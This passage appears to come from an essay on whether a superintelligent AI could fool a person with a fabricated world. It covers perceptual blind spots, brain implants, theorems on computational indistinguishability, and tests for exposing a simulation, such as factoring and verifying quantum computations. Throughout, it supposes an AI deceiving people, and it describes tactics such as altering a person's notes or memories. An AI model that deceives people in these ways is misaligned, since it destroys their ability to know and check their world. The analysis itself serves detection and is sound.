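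People can also miss changes in the middle of a scene. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked passers-by for directions, two people carried a door between them, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. About half of the passers-by didn't notice. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* reports a similar failure in shared virtual reality, where two speakers exchanged bodies during an event and a substantial proportion of the audience missed it, even though the speakers had very different voices and accents. But the passers-by had never met the stranger before, and they would surely have noticed if someone they knew well had been replaced.

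Dennett's later work helps to explain these failures and weakens his own argument about the coin. In *Living on the Edge* (Dennett, 1993), he considers someone who walks into a room covered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe. The person seems to see them all sharply, but Dennett argues that this doesn't show the brain represents each one in detail. If it doesn't, the simulator need not draw each one in detail either, as long as any photograph is sharp by the time the person looks straight at it. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so the simulator would have to sharpen each photograph quickly.

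People deliberately use only a tiny part of what their senses take in. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English text carries roughly one bit per character, so typing conveys about ten bits per second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found similar rates for speech, games and memory contests. Bostrom's figure for the senses is ten million times higher. The low rate limits how many things a person can consciously check in a day, but the simulator cannot rely on it completely, because the body also reacts to faults the person has not consciously noticed. In virtual reality, for example, small delays and mismatched movements can make people feel sick before they know why.

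### How close brain interfaces are to replacing the senses

Everyone in the headset experiments knew that they were wearing a headset. The person who wakes up in the false flat would feel it on their face, so the simulator would have to deliver its signals directly to the nerves or the brain. Existing implants carry far fewer signals than the nerves do:

| Sense | Nerve fibres that normally carry it | Channels in an implant |
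|---|---|---|
| Sight | About 1 million per eye | 378 (the PRIMA retinal implant) |
| Hearing | About 30,000 per ear | 12 to 22 (typical cochlear implants) |
| Touch | About 17,000 per hand | 64 (an experimental implant in the brain) |

These devices can greatly help people who have lost a sense. In a trial published in 2025, PRIMA let people with severe macular degeneration read letters again, though only in black and white. Many people with cochlear implants can follow speech, but music often sounds distorted to them. Electrodes in the brain's touch area can produce a feeling of pressure or tingling in a particular finger. They cannot yet reproduce the feel of sand, partly because each electrode activates many neurons at once, whereas a real touch activates a precise pattern.

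The simulator would also need to read the person's movements. Neuralink's implant records from about a thousand electrodes in a small patch of the brain, which is enough for paralysed people to steer a computer cursor by thought. A simulated body would have to reproduce the movements of every finger, the tongue and the muscles that keep a standing person balanced.

Finally, the simulator would have to block the real senses. Existing implants add signals without blocking the body's own, so someone walking through a simulated kitchen would also feel the bed they were lying on. Dennett's scientists avoided this problem by removing the brain from the body, which surgeons cannot do without killing the patient.

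## Can a more powerful mind always fool a weaker one?

A more powerful mind may not always be able to fool a weaker one, because noticing a fake often takes less skill than making one. A four-year-old who cannot draw a face can still see that a portrait of their mother looks wrong. Still, a chess grandmaster can set traps that a beginner never notices, and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of us than a grandmaster is of a beginner.

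Computer scientists have studied this kind of contest since the early 1980s, mostly for cryptography. They call a test for telling real data from simulated data a distinguisher. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs "real" for real data and for simulated data, written |p(t) − q(t)| in the definition of a convincing simulation. If someone is equally likely to receive real or simulated data, a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.05 lets them guess correctly 52.5% of the time.

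Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no test below a stated circuit size has an advantage greater than ε. Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates, such as AND and NOT, that a computation needs. It measures how much computing an observer can do.

### A fake that defeats stronger observers

The classic example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, but the generator can produce at most 2^128 of them, so its output is far from truly random.

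An observer with unlimited computing power could detect the generator by running it on every seed and checking whether any seed produces the string in question. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. Cryptographers assume that no test of a good generator is much faster, and everyday encryption depends on that assumption.

The generator needs only a fraction of a second on a phone, yet a supercomputer could not tell its output from a random string. A weak simulator can therefore fool a much stronger observer, at least when any random-looking string will do. Imitating the world is harder because the simulator has to match something in particular.

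### Faking real outcomes

The theory that comes closest to this harder task began as research on prediction. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that estimate, for example, a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years. Each patient either survives or does not, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 70% was right for that person. Dwork and colleagues asked instead whether fake outcomes based on the predictions could pass for real ones.

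Let i be a patient picked at random from the real population, and let o\*ᵢ be what really happened to them, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The predictor p̃ gives the patient a probability p̃ᵢ. The simulator then tosses a coin that lands on 1 with that probability, and the result is the fake outcome õᵢ. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in a stated class,

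|Pr[A(i, o\*ᵢ; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ; p̃) = 1]| ≤ ε

In words, every test must output 1 almost equally often whether real patients are paired with their real outcomes or with fake ones. The p̃ after the semicolon means that a test may also have some access to the predictor.

A predictor can pass every feasible test and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive, the other half are certain to die, and no feasible test can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a one-half probability of survival will then pass. Dwork and colleagues accept that people can therefore learn an incorrect model of the world that no feasible test will expose.

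### Guess, get caught, correct

A simulator can be much simpler than the real process it imitates and still fool every observer of a given size. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved this in 2009 in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. Their result, now known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, is that for every real process, however complex, every size s and every margin ε, some simulator of size roughly s/ε² fools all observers of size s to within ε.

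The proof builds the simulator by trial and error. Let g(x) be the true probability that input x has outcome 1, and let h(x) be the simulator's probability for the same outcome.

1. Start with a guess, such as h(x) = ½ for every x.
2. Look for a test of size s or less that catches h with an advantage greater than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, shift h by up to ε on the inputs where the test reacts to the outcome, in the direction that reduces the test's advantage. Replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
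4. Go back to step 2.

For example, suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients are over 70, that each of them has a 30% chance of surviving, and that ε is 0.05. The simulator starts by giving every patient a 50% chance of surviving. One test gives the verdict "real" whenever a patient is over 70 and survived, which is the case for 12% of the real records and 20% of the simulated ones. The test's advantage is 0.08, so the simulator lowers its prediction for the over-70s to 45%. This reduces the advantage to 0.06, which is still above ε. A second correction, to 40%, reduces it to 0.04, and this test no longer catches the simulator. The prediction is still ten percentage points too high, but the simulator only has to correct errors that some test can detect.

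The loop might seem able to go on forever, since fixing one fault could create another. It stops because every correction brings h closer to g overall. To see this, let f(x) be the change in the test's chance of answering "real" when the outcome changes from 0 to 1, with its sign reversed if necessary so that the test's advantage equals the average of f(g − h). The average squared error after a correction is

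E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2ε E[f(g − h)] + ε² E[f²]

where E means the average over all inputs. The test caught the simulator, so E[f(g − h)] is greater than ε and the middle term removes more than 2ε². The last term adds back at most ε², because f always lies between −1 and 1. Each correction therefore reduces the squared error by more than ε². Cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 can only help, because g never leaves that range.

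The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² corrections. For ε = 0.05, the loop stops after at most 400 corrections. If every prediction starts at one half, none is off by more than one half, so the squared error starts at ¼ or less and the limit drops to 100. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) also allows for rounding h at every step, which raises the limit to 133.

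The finished simulator consists mainly of the tests that earlier versions failed, plus some arithmetic to combine them. With 400 corrections, it is only about 400 times as large as the largest observer. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If we count each operation as one gate, a simulator that could pass every test a brain might perform in one second would need 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to produce each fake outcome. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second could do that in 0.04 to 40 seconds.

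This guarantee covers every possible test of size s, so an observer can't beat the simulator by ingenuity alone. They would need more computation, more observations or better access.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) connects the lemma to multiaccuracy, a concept from fairness research that gives an equivalent description of it. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average within each group in a specified collection. In the hospital, the simulator has to get the average approximately right for the over-70s, for smokers, and for any other group that a small enough test can pick out. It can be wrong about individuals as long as the errors cancel within each group.

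An advantage of 0.05 is small for one observation, but in the worst case the advantages from separate observations add up, so an observer who sees m independent examples could have an advantage of up to mε. To keep the total below 0.05 for a thousand examples, the simulator would need a margin of 0.00005 for each, and the limit on corrections would rise from 400 to 400 million. This limit therefore grows quickly with the number of things the observer looks at.

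### Can the simulator be the weaker one?

Pseudorandom generators fool observers much stronger than themselves, and it would be alarming if simulators of the real world could always do the same. Trevisan and colleagues showed that they cannot. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, give a version of the argument:

1. Choose any size W for the simulator. There are a great many circuits of that size, but their number is finite.
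2. Consider a family of rules that each assign 0 or 1 to every input in a random-looking way. For any one simulator, a rule picked at random from the family is extremely unlikely to match it on two-thirds of the inputs.
3. The chance is so small that, even after adding it up over all simulators of size W, at least one rule is left that none of them matches that well. Let this rule be the real process.
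4. An observer only moderately larger than W can compute the rule. They work out the right answer and check whether the outcome agrees with it. Real outcomes always agree, but simulated ones agree less than two-thirds of the time.

The observer is not fooled because they can do a calculation that the simulator cannot. This is the difficulty with Bostrom's example of the laptop, whose owner can check its multiplication on paper.

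Dwork and Tankala nevertheless found simulators, which they call supersimulators, that fool observers larger than themselves. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026) presents the result in its current form. It does not contradict the argument above, because the two differ in whether the process or the size is fixed first. Let k be any whole number, such as 2 or 100.

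- It is false that for every process and every size s, some simulator of size s fools all observers of size sᵏ.
- It is true that for every process there is at least one size s at which some simulator of size s fools all observers of size sᵏ.

The argument against small simulators depends on choosing a process that is slightly too hard for a simulator of fixed size. The supersimulator theorem lets the simulator's size depend on the process, so if a process is slightly too hard for one simulator, a larger one may work.

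The search for a suitable size must end, again because the squared error limits how many times the simulator can fail. The sizes to try form a sequence, each roughly the k-th power of the one before. A simulator of the first size either fools all observers of the next size or is caught by one of them. If it is caught, it incorporates the test that caught it, which makes it about as large as that observer, and tries again against observers one size larger. Each failure reduces the squared error by a fixed amount. By the 2025 paper's bound, at ε = 0.05 the simulator can fail at most 133 times before it reaches a size at which it fools all observers of the next size.

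The sizes involved are enormous, however. With k = 2, the exponent doubles at every rung and can reach 2¹³³, or about 10⁴⁰. For inputs of n bits, the theorem therefore guarantees only that a suitable size exists somewhere below about n^(10⁴⁰). A table of the right answer for every input needs about 2ⁿ entries, which is smaller than that bound unless the inputs are longer than about 10⁴² bits. For inputs of any realistic length, the guarantee adds nothing to the fact that a complete table of answers would fool everyone.

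These figures are upper limits, so a suitable simulator for a particular process might be much smaller. Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to prove theorems about which properties of data a small sample can reveal, and the simulator's size hardly matters for that purpose. Their result shows that greater computing power alone does not determine whether a simulation fools an observer, but it does not give a weak AI a practical way to fool strong observers.

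### Observers who ask questions

In the hospital example, the observer sees a record and gives a verdict. Dwork and colleagues also consider observers with better access, using the example of a medical board that audits the predictor. They define four levels:

| Level | What the board sees besides patients and outcomes | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing else | About s/ε² |
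| Sample access | The prediction for each patient in the sample | About s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any other patients it asks about | About s × q^(c/ε²), for q questions |
| Code access | The predictor's program | About d^(2^(c/ε²)), for patient records of d bits |

Here c is a constant that the theorems leave unspecified. The last row assumes that the board's tests grow as a fixed power of the length of the program they read.

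The jump at the third level comes from how the simulator absorbs tests. When a test asks the predictor q questions, the corrected predictor must contain q copies of its previous version to answer them, so each correction makes it about q times larger. With ten questions and 400 corrections, the final predictor would be about 10⁴⁰⁰ times as large as the test. At the fourth level, a test has to be larger than the predictor just to read its program, so each correction raises the size to a power, as on the ladder of supersimulators. Dwork and Tankala point out that supersimulators were already implicit in this construction.

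Better engineering could not avoid all of this growth. Dwork and colleagues proved that some processes have no small predictor that passes at the third level, assuming a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it seems. The problem is to count the groups of k points in a network that are all linked to one another.

Their proof shows how a weak observer can use a simulator's power to test it. The real process in the proof answers questions of increasing difficulty, and someone who knows the answers at one level can easily work out an answer at the next. The board checks the easiest answers itself. To check a harder one, it asks the predictor for several answers from the level below, combines them, and compares the result with the predictor's answer. If the predictor makes occasional mistakes, the board can get around them by asking the same question in several disguised forms. The board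 can therefore check answers it could never have computed alone, and the predictor has to get the hardest ones right to pass.

Some courts use algorithms to estimate the risk posed by defendants. The authors therefore argue that auditors should at least be able to put their own questions to such an algorithm, because a record of its past predictions permits only weaker tests.

A person in a fabricated flat can also ask questions, by choosing which drawer to open or what to say to their sister. Most of these questions do not build on one another as those in the counting problem do, so they do not make the flat as hard to fake. But the guarantee that a fake needs only about s/ε² computation no longer applies once the observer can choose what to ask.

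### Worlds too large to write down

A simulated world may contain more facts than any computer can store. For example, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ entries. Hu and colleagues study how to imitate a particular object of this size, such as a table or a network, after seeing only a small sample of it.

The simulator calculates each entry of the object only when someone needs it, and never writes the whole object down. This is a mathematical version of on-demand detail. To keep its answers consistent, it derives them from a short random seed, as many video games do with their terrain.

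Some facts concern the object as a whole. Suppose an imaginary population must contain exactly a billion survivors. If the simulator tossed a separate coin for each person, the total would be slightly wrong. Hu and colleagues instead divide the billion between two halves of the population, then divide each half's share between two quarters, and so on. The simulator can then decide whether any one person survived without listing the others, and the total stays exact. It estimates the shares from samples of the real object, so small errors build up with each division. Hu and colleagues therefore stop dividing before they reach individuals and use a different method to fill in the smallest groups.

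All of this works for observers who receive entries at random, but Hu and colleagues also prove that it can fail if observers choose which entries to look at. Suppose each entry in the real table is the result of a fair coin toss. If the simulator has not looked up the entry for x, it can only guess. If there is a possible observer for every entry, one of them will look at x, so the simulator would have to look up the entire table first to be sure of fooling all of them.

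This result is less of an obstacle to a deceiver than it appears. For two worlds to be indistinguishable, every test must have the same outcome in both, even if the observer doesn't know which outcome is right. But a deceiver only has to match what the observer both knows and can check.

Hu and colleagues' last impossibility result is more serious because it concerns observers who do know the answer. Suppose the real outcomes follow a rule that the observer knows and the simulator does not. To fool this observer to within ε, the simulator must predict the rule's output correctly for at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the inputs, which is 90% when ε is 0.05. It therefore has to learn the rule, and some rules are practically impossible to learn from examples. Cryptographers deliberately construct such rules using a secret key.

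### From the theorems to a false flat

The secret key also shows why an existence proof may not help a deceiver. If the key has 128 bits, a small program that contains it can reproduce every outcome perfectly, so the kind of simulator described by the regularity lemma exists. But a superintelligence without the key would have to find that program among 2¹²⁸ similar ones. The construction in the proof requires measuring how well each test distinguishes the simulator's outcomes from real ones, and the lemma assumes that the builder already knows how each test responds to real outcomes.

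In practice, the knowledge would have to come from observing the world. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) studies how many real examples a learner needs and quotes an earlier bound proportional to ε⁻⁴ log(N/εδ), where N is the number of tests to pass and δ is the acceptable chance that learning fails. For a million tests, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3.4 million examples, multiplied by an unspecified constant. A hospital network might have that many records, but nobody has 3.4 million independent examples of how one woman talks to her brother about their childhood. The simulator would have to rely on less data and on what people have in common.

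The theorems also cover much less than a simulated world. In outcome indistinguishability, only a single bit about a real patient is fake, whereas the simulator of the flat has to invent the ceiling, the kettle and the sister. Trevisan and colleagues extend their result to whole pieces of data, but the simulator is efficient only if the data are already close to random. Its size grows in proportion to a power of 2ᵏ, where k is the number of bits by which the data fall short of complete randomness. If a photograph has a million bits and a good program can compress it to 100,000 without loss, k is around 900,000, and the guarantee is useless.

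They mention a much simpler method, suggested by the computer scientist Elad Verbin, in which the simulator collects enough real examples and plays them back at random. A few billion recorded scenes would be enough to fool every test of up to a million gates to within 0.05, even if the simulator did not understand them. This resembles the headset experiment in which people took old video for a live view. But the method works only on an observer who judges after seeing a single scene. Someone who watched for long enough would start to recognise scenes, and someone who tried to move something in a scene would fail.

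The observers in these theorems examine the simulated world from outside. Each receives some examples, perhaps asks some questions, and gives a verdict. For someone living in the simulation, what they see next depends on what they have done. They can water a plant in spring and see in summer whether it has grown, or remember a small oddity for years until a second one makes it seem important. The theorems for single examples do not cover such a person. One could treat a whole life as one very long test, but then the simulator would have to answer a question every time the person moved. The guaranteed size grows like q^(c/ε²), where q is the number of questions, so it is too large to be useful when q is in the millions.

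Finally, the regularity lemma applies only to observers up to a size fixed in advance. A simulator that fools every test of a million gates may fail against one of two million, so an observer can escape the guarantee by getting a faster computer or a friend's help. This would be harder in a fully fabricated flat, because the simulator would also produce any computer the person bought and any friend they phoned. If the AI falsifies only a video call or a column of readings, the computer and the friend are real, and the observer may become stronger than the simulator was designed to fool.

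## What tests could a person run from inside?

An observer can sometimes test a simulator that has more computing power than they do, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku for repeated digits, even if they could never have solved it. A person in the fabricated flat could therefore set problems far too hard for them to solve and check whether the world around them produces the right answers.

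### Asking for the factors of a large number

Factoring is the standard example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from their product can take an enormous amount of computation. According to Scientific American, RSA Security began publishing such products in 1991 as a public challenge and kept the primes secret. One of them, RSA-896, has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it on 19 September 2026 with the AI model Claude, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors.

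A person can check the last six digits of the answer in a minute. The factors end in 557919 and 513489. Multiplying those endings gives 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269391. Each factor has 135 digits, so a complete check by hand takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a patient person could finish in about a week.

Finding the factors took up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives a more detailed account for RSA-260, a slightly smaller number that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored 16 days earlier. It puts that calculation at about 4,900 chip-days, or more than 13 years on a single chip.

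If the person in the flat asks for the factors of a large number and gets them, something in their environment either did the computation or already had the answer. They cannot tell exactly how much computation it did, because methods improve. Lu made the main stage of the calculation about ten times cheaper without any new mathematics. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had found a cheaper way to factor keys. A superintelligence might know a far better method.

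A correct answer also doesn't show that the flat is real, because the simulator might have computers that can factor large numbers, just as the real world does. A wrong answer, or none, would suggest that the flat is simulated, but the simulator could blame a broken internet connection or a bill the person can't afford. A correct answer could also be suspicious if the problem was too hard. Ordinary computers still can't feasibly factor a 2,048-bit RSA number, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, so it would be suspicious if someone's laptop in the flat did it overnight.

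The person has to choose a number whose factors the simulator doesn't already know. The factors of RSA-896 are now public, so the simulator could look them up. If the person multiplied two primes of their own on paper, the simulator would see the primes, because it computes the paper. If they rolled dice to choose the digits, it could control the rolls to produce a number whose factors it knew. The safest method is to make up several hundred digits in their head. Arbitrary numbers are often easier to factor than products of two large primes, so the number would have to be longer to be as hard to factor.

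The simulator could also cheat by changing the number to be factored. It could choose two primes, multiply them, and replace the number on the person's notepad with the product. Few people remember 270 digits, and the simulator can easily find primes whose product begins and ends with whichever digits the person remembers.

Memorising the whole number would prevent this, and competitors in memory sports can learn more than 500 digits in five minutes. The person would then need to check the claimed factors in their head. They could think of a random six-digit prime r and find the remainders when the number and each factor are divided by r. If the factors are right, the product of their remainders will leave the same remainder as the number when divided by r. If they are wrong, their product differs from the true number by less than 10²⁷⁰. At most 53 of the 68,906 six-digit primes can divide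 a difference of that size, so a wrong answer would pass the check less than once in a thousand times. The arithmetic would be very difficult to do mentally, but the simulator could not interfere with it without reading or altering the person's thoughts.

With a simulated observer, it could do both, or simply pause them until it had found the factors.

### Evidence that something else exists

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore used the same difference between finding and checking for a more basic purpose. In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), Schwitzgebel tries to refute radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except his own stream of conscious experience. If that were true, he reasons, nothing in the universe should calculate, remember or plan better than he does. He ran three experiments in one day, using himself as the subject:

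- **Prime numbers.** He spent about two seconds guessing whether each of 20 four-digit numbers was prime, then let a spreadsheet answer, and finally worked out the truth by hand. He was right about 11 numbers and the spreadsheet about 19. When he repeated the experiment with Roman numerals, he got 13 right and the spreadsheet again got 19. Both of the spreadsheet's apparent errors turned out to be slips in his own working.
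- **Memory.** Moore read him 20 three-digit numbers, of which he could recall seven. Moore then showed him what was supposedly the same list and said that the numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012. Schwitzgebel confirmed this by hand. He recalled eight items from a similar list of letters, which Moore had made by taking every other letter from a famous speech by Martin Luther King.
- **Chess.** He played Moore 20 times at about five seconds a move. He lost 17 games and drew one.

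The memory experiment is the cleverest, because Schwitzgebel had to show that the second list matched the first even where he had forgotten it. The seven numbers he remembered fitted the rule Moore revealed afterwards. Schwitzgebel estimated about a one-in-a-million chance that some simple rule would fit them by accident. Something must therefore have kept the rest of the list while it was absent from his mind.

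Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that this something might be an evil demon or a computer. A simulator could easily test numbers for primality, store a list and win at chess, so the person in the flat would get the same results. The experiments also assume that memory is reliable for the few hours they take. A simulator that could edit Schwitzgebel's memory would not need to keep the original list, since it could make up a new one and change his memory to match.

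### Questioning a quantum computer

Some claims have no short answer that a person can check by multiplying. Suppose the sister says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and the person can't taste it. For each glass, the person could secretly toss a coin to choose the brand, then ask her to name it. If she were only guessing, she would name 20 glasses in a row correctly about once in a million attempts.

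Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover random questions, and a prover making a false claim will almost certainly fail. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. For example, a verifier could check that White has a forced win in a board game of limited length without being able to play the game well.

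The cola test fails in the fabricated flat because the simulator knows which cola it put in the glass. Shamir's method avoids this problem because the person doesn't have to keep anything secret from the simulator. It is a "public coin" test, a term *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) uses for tests in which all the messages from the verifier, here the person, are fresh random bits. The simulator may see each question as soon as the person asks it but must not be able to predict it, so the person would again have to avoid using dice, which the simulator controls.

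A verifier with only an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's results, even though an ordinary computer apparently cannot repeat a large quantum calculation. Earlier methods required the verifier to own a small quantum computer or to test two entangled quantum computers that could not communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) describes a method that requires neither.

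Her method uses a function f with a secret. Each output of f comes from exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁. Anyone can calculate f, but only someone who knows the secret, called a trapdoor, can work backwards from an output to both inputs. A simple test based on f, which Zvika Brakerski and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows how this exposes an ordinary computer:

1. The verifier creates f and its trapdoor, and tells the prover only f.
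2. The prover applies f to a quantum combination of every possible input and measures the output, y. This leaves it with a combination of just x₀ and x₁. It sends y to the verifier.
3. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for either of the two inputs. On tails, it asks for a string of bits, not all 0, that has a 1 in an even number of the places where x₀ and x₁ differ.
4. The verifier uses the trapdoor to check the reply.

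If x₀ is 0110 and x₁ is 1010, for example, they differ in the first two places. On tails, 1101 is then a correct reply and 0100 is not.

A quantum computer can reply correctly to either heads or tails by choosing how to measure its combination, but it can't do both, because measuring destroys the combination. An ordinary computer can choose an input and calculate y from it, so it can always reply correctly to heads. On tails it has to guess, because it doesn't know the other input, and it is right half the time. It therefore passes three-quarters of the tests. If an ordinary computer did much better, the verifier could copy it halfway through the test and ask one copy for each reply. Together, the replies would reveal something about the pair of inputs that the function is designed to hide.

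Mahadev extended this idea from showing that a machine is quantum to checking its results. The protocol first translates the calculation into a question about energy, in which a low-energy state exists if and only if the claimed answer is true. The prover must then commit to a quantum state by sending an output like y for every qubit. The verifier receives these outputs before choosing whether to test the commitment or use the measurements. It can estimate the state's energy from the measurements, so the prover has no state that would support a false answer.

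A prover with a false answer passes one run of Mahadev's test at most about three-quarters of the time, according to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019). Its chance of passing all fifty of fifty separate runs is less than one in a million.

These guarantees depend on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, which involves solving a large set of equations that each contain a small random error. Mahadev assumes that no quantum computer can solve it efficiently. If that is right and the trapdoor stays secret, a machine that keeps passing the simple test must be either a quantum computer or an ordinary computer with exponentially large resources.

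A superintelligence might know a faster way to solve the equations. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard partly because it is connected to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published attacks on some lattice problems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes these attacks as theoretical and says they would need a quantum computer the size of a galaxy. The attacks show that AI can find attacks in this area that people had missed, but they do not show that Mahadev's assumption is false.

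Other tests have already failed. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) distinguishes tests based on factoring, on learning with errors, and on sampling, in which a quantum computer produces random results with a characteristic pattern. Sampling is easier for existing quantum computers, but an ordinary computer typically needs exponential time to check the results. A recent proposal tried to avoid this problem by building error detection into the experiment, and its supporters posted two demonstrations on IBM's quantum hardware. Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced both on eight graphics processors in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). On a scale where 1 is perfect, their version of the 64-qubit experiment scored at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum computer.

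Mahadev's test has a more basic problem in the fabricated flat, because the simulator also computes the person's own computer, which is supposed to be the verifier. The simulator can therefore read the trapdoor or make the screen show that the test has succeeded. Factoring is better suited to the flat because it does not require the person to keep a trapdoor on a machine. Mahadev's test is more useful when the person's computer is real and an AI elsewhere reports the result of a quantum calculation. It could then expose an AI that had made up the result, but not one that used a real quantum computer for the calculation and lied about everything else.

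### Looking for the grid

Physicists have proposed looking for faults in the laws of nature. They already simulate small pieces of the universe, a few millionths of a nanometre across, by dividing space into a grid of cubes. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage (2012) asked what people would notice if someone had simulated our whole universe this way.

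A grid gives space preferred directions. Let p be a very fast particle's momentum and E its energy, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant both equal 1. In ordinary space, E² is almost exactly p² whichever way the particle is going. On the simplest cubic grid, with spacing b,

- E² ≈ p² − b²p⁴/12 if the particle moves along an edge of the cubes;
- E² ≈ p² − b²p⁴/36 if it moves along a diagonal through opposite corners.

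The error relative to p² grows with the square of the momentum, so cosmic rays provide the best test. The most energetic have about ten million times the energy of a proton in the largest particle accelerator, so the error would be about a hundred trillion times larger. A grid also cannot carry waves shorter than two of its spacings, which sets a maximum momentum. Since cosmic rays reach about 10²⁰ electronvolts, Beane and colleagues concluded that the spacing could be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, which is 6,000 times finer than the grid in Vazza's low-resolution Earth.

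The 2012 paper "Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" suggested that if a simulation's spatial grid were coarser than expected, it might produce a pattern in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. In 2017 the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina reported that more high-energy cosmic rays come from one side of the sky than from the other. A cubic grid would not explain this, because such a grid would affect opposite directions equally.

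Tests of relativity have since tightened the limit. On a grid, high-energy light would travel slightly slower than low-energy light. A 2024 analysis by the LHAASO observatory in China found no sign of this difference in speed in gamma rays from an explosion about two billion light years away. For the simplest kind of grid, the result implies a spacing of no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks relativity is a serious problem for the claim that the universe is a simulation. Relativity requires the laws of physics to be the same for observers moving at any constant velocity, and a grid of bits breaks this rule by defining a state of rest. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, agreed with her that the simulation hypothesis explains nothing, but denied that continuous symmetries such as this one are an obstacle. Research on quantum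 gravity suggests that about 10¹²² qubits could describe the observable universe. If so, smooth space and its symmetries would be approximations that emerge from something finite. In the comments, he added that for some quantum theories, a simulator could make the grid so fine "that no one could tell the difference".

Hossenfelder replied that she had not said it was impossible, only that nobody currently knows how to do it, so people who say we live in a simulation should first show that it can be done. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports a related objection of hers about leaving out small-scale detail. Climate models approximate what happens inside each grid cell, and these approximations work only because scientists can check them against observations of the real climate.

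Aaronson is right that symmetry doesn't make a simulation impossible. On the simplest grid, halving the spacing reduces the error to a quarter, so the simulator can make the error as small as it likes. But each halving gives it eight times as many cells to update twice as often, which multiplies the work by 16. Hossenfelder is right that something has to supply this computing power, and that no one has yet written a program that reproduces all of known physics.

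A clever simulator could hide the grid with less computation. Beane and colleagues assumed that the simulator used an early and fairly crude method, but physicists already know how to add corrections that cancel the largest grid errors. Failing to find a grid therefore rules out only simulations that use particular methods.

The search is useless to the person in the flat. A cosmic ray above 10²⁰ electronvolts hits any given square kilometre about once a century, so they would have to rely on an observatory's published results. Their simulator only has to display those results, which it could copy from the real ones, so it doesn't need to compute cosmic rays on a grid or otherwise.

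*On Testing the Simulation Theory* (Tom Campbell, Houman Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) proposed looking for signs that a simulator fills in details only when a person looks. If physicists send particles one at a time through two slits, the particles build up a striped pattern, but the stripes vanish if a detector records which slit each one went through. In standard quantum mechanics, it makes no difference whether anyone reads the record. Campbell and colleagues suggested that a simulator might save work by waiting until someone does, in which case the stripes might return if the record were destroyed unread. A simulator could avoid detection by storing one bit per particle to record its slit, whether or not anyone would read it.

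### Which simulations the tests could expose

The tests differ in which of the four kinds of simulation they could expose:

| Test | Perfect copy | World for simulated observers | Full sensory replacement | Partial fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number made up in the head | No | Only if the simulator leaves the observer's mind alone | Yes, if the simulator is too slow | Yes, if someone is faking a powerful computer |
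| Schwitzgebel and Moore's experiments | No | No | No | No |
| Mahadev's test | No | No, if the simulator controls the verifier | No, for the same reason | Yes, if someone is faking a quantum result |
| Searching for a grid | No | Yes, if the simulator uses a coarse grid | No | No |
| Destroying unread records | No | Yes, if the simulator skips unread records | No | No |

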